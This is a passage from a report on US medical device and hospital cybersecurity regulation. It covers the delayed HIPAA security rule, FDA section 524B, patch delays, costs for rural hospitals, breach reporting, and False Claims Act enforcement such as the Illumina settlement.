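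In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter requirements, including network segmentation, a list of equipment and the ability to restore critical systems within 72 hours. The EHR Association, which represents suppliers of records systems, says HHS has since taken the final rule off its current agenda, so the older rule will stay in force until at least July 2027.

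A HIPAA rule separate from the delayed security rule became final in November 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that this rule concerns privacy and gives patients faster access to their records.

The EHR Association objects that the security proposal relies on "authoritative sources" without naming them. Passwords, for example, would have to follow those sources' current recommendations. A hospital could buy a system in good faith and then find that an inspector preferred a different source. But a rule that names a particular method can become outdated. The imaging standard still accepts the old hash function MD5. HHS could meet both concerns by publishing a list of accepted sources and updating it regularly.

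### Equipment sold before the rules

Section 524B applies only to submissions made after it took effect, so it does not directly cover a scanner that a hospital bought in 2021 and may use until 2031 or later. Hospitals will have a mix of covered and uncovered devices for many years.

This gap is only partial. Congress expressly preserved the FDA's existing authority over older devices, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, so the agency can still act if a flaw makes one unsafe. If a maker changes an older device in a way that requires a new submission, that submission must meet section 524B, even if the change has nothing to do with security. For a change such as a new sterilisation method, the FDA accepts shorter documents but still requires an SBOM.

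Neither safeguard guarantees a fix for a scanner that the maker no longer sells or updates. The FDA recommends that makers warn customers before support ends and explain which risks will pass to them. A warning helps a hospital budget for a replacement, but a hospital that can't afford one could have to use an insecure machine for years. Europe has a similar problem, because many products certified under its older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028.

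### Fixes that hospitals don't install

A maker can meet its duty to make a fix available while hospitals continue to use the vulnerable version. The time that a device remains exposed after someone discovers a flaw has two parts:

time exposed = time to release a fix + time to install it

Suppose the maker of the lung nodule program releases a fix in 30 days and a hospital takes another 120 days to install it. The program is exposed for 150 days, and section 524B governs only the first 30. Halving the maker's time would shorten the exposure by 15 days, while halving the hospital's time would shorten it by 60 days.

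Hospitals can take this long without being careless. In Health-ISAC's *Cybercriminals Flock to Healthcare Businesses as Attacks Surge*, Errol Weiss, the organisation's chief security officer, says that hospital security chiefs struggle most to get enough resources, including money to hire and keep experienced staff. They also have trouble finding and patching old devices. As WannaCry showed, some hospitals can't install a fix themselves because the manufacturer manages the software.

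The FDA recommends that device makers measure how long a fix takes to reach devices in use, as far as they know, and include the figure in later submissions. If those figures were public, hospitals could use them to compare products, and a maker whose fixes arrive slowly would have a commercial reason to make updates easier to install.

### Can small hospitals afford more rules?

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, who studied the San Diego ransomware attack, argued that earlier policy had contributed to hospitals' problems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they criticised the HITECH Act, a 2009 law that paid hospitals more the sooner they adopted electronic records. Security was not a major consideration, and the money hospitals got to connect their systems did not necessarily cover protecting them.

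Dameff also said that rural hospitals were losing money and depended on their communities to survive. HHS estimated that its proposed HIPAA rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year across all the organisations it covers. A large hospital group can spread the cost of a security team over many sites, while a rural hospital may have one or two people for all its IT. If a hospital paid for better security by cutting nursing or emergency care, its patients could be worse off.

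This is a strong case for funding, but a weaker one against any minimum standard. An outage can do particular harm in a rural area because the next hospital may be far away. Rules for makers also help small hospitals, because one company can fix a flaw once for every customer, whereas hundreds of hospitals would each have to find a way around it. Makers may raise prices to cover the cost, but this is probably cheaper than having each hospital do the work.

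Tully also criticized regulation for concentrating on the privacy of patient data rather than the availability of care. This criticism applies well to the breach reporting rules. Under the HITECH Act, hospitals must promptly report breaches that affect 500 or more patients. But Dameff told the conference, "We're flying blind right now," and said these reports contain too little information to help researchers.

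The same criticism applies to altered results, which Tully and Dameff did not discuss in the reported remarks. A hospital could correctly report how many patients' files an intruder had opened even if no one had checked whether the intruder changed them. A question about changed files would be easy to add to the breach report form and would at least prompt hospitals to check.

### Who punishes a maker that breaks the rules?

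The FDA's clearest power is to keep an insecure product off the market, but it also has powers after sale. According to the FDA, a device maker that fails in its duty to maintain secure processes and provide fixes commits a prohibited act under US law, so the government can take it to court.

Terms such as "reasonable time" make a violation hard to prove. A maker that took six months to release a fix could argue that it needed the time for clinical testing, and sometimes it would be right. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce but might encourage companies to release fixes before testing them properly. The FDA could instead make enforcement easier by holding each company to the timetable in its own plan.

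The US government has also used the False Claims Act, a general fraud law that lets it recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for federal payment. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, would pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses between 2016 and 2023, and had falsely stated that its software met cybersecurity standards.

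The settlement included no finding that Illumina was liable. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine, so it didn't need to show that a patient had been harmed. This matters for flaws that could change results, because any harm they cause may be almost impossible to trace. In April 2023 the FDA had warned that a flaw in some Illumina machines could let an intruder alter their results, though it had no reports of anyone doing so.

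The False Claims Act also covers conduct that predates section 524B, as most of the sales in the Illumina case did. It rewards insiders who bring cases, and the former Illumina employee who brought this one received $1.9 million of the settlement. An employee may know about a weakness years before a regulator does, especially if it never causes an obvious failure.

But the Act covers only claims on federal money, and a company that sells an insecure product without making false statements about it may not have broken it. The penalty was small for Illumina, at less than 0.25% of its annual revenue of over $4 billion. A settlement of that size could bankrupt the small company that makes the lung nodule program, leaving its hospitals with no one to patch the software.
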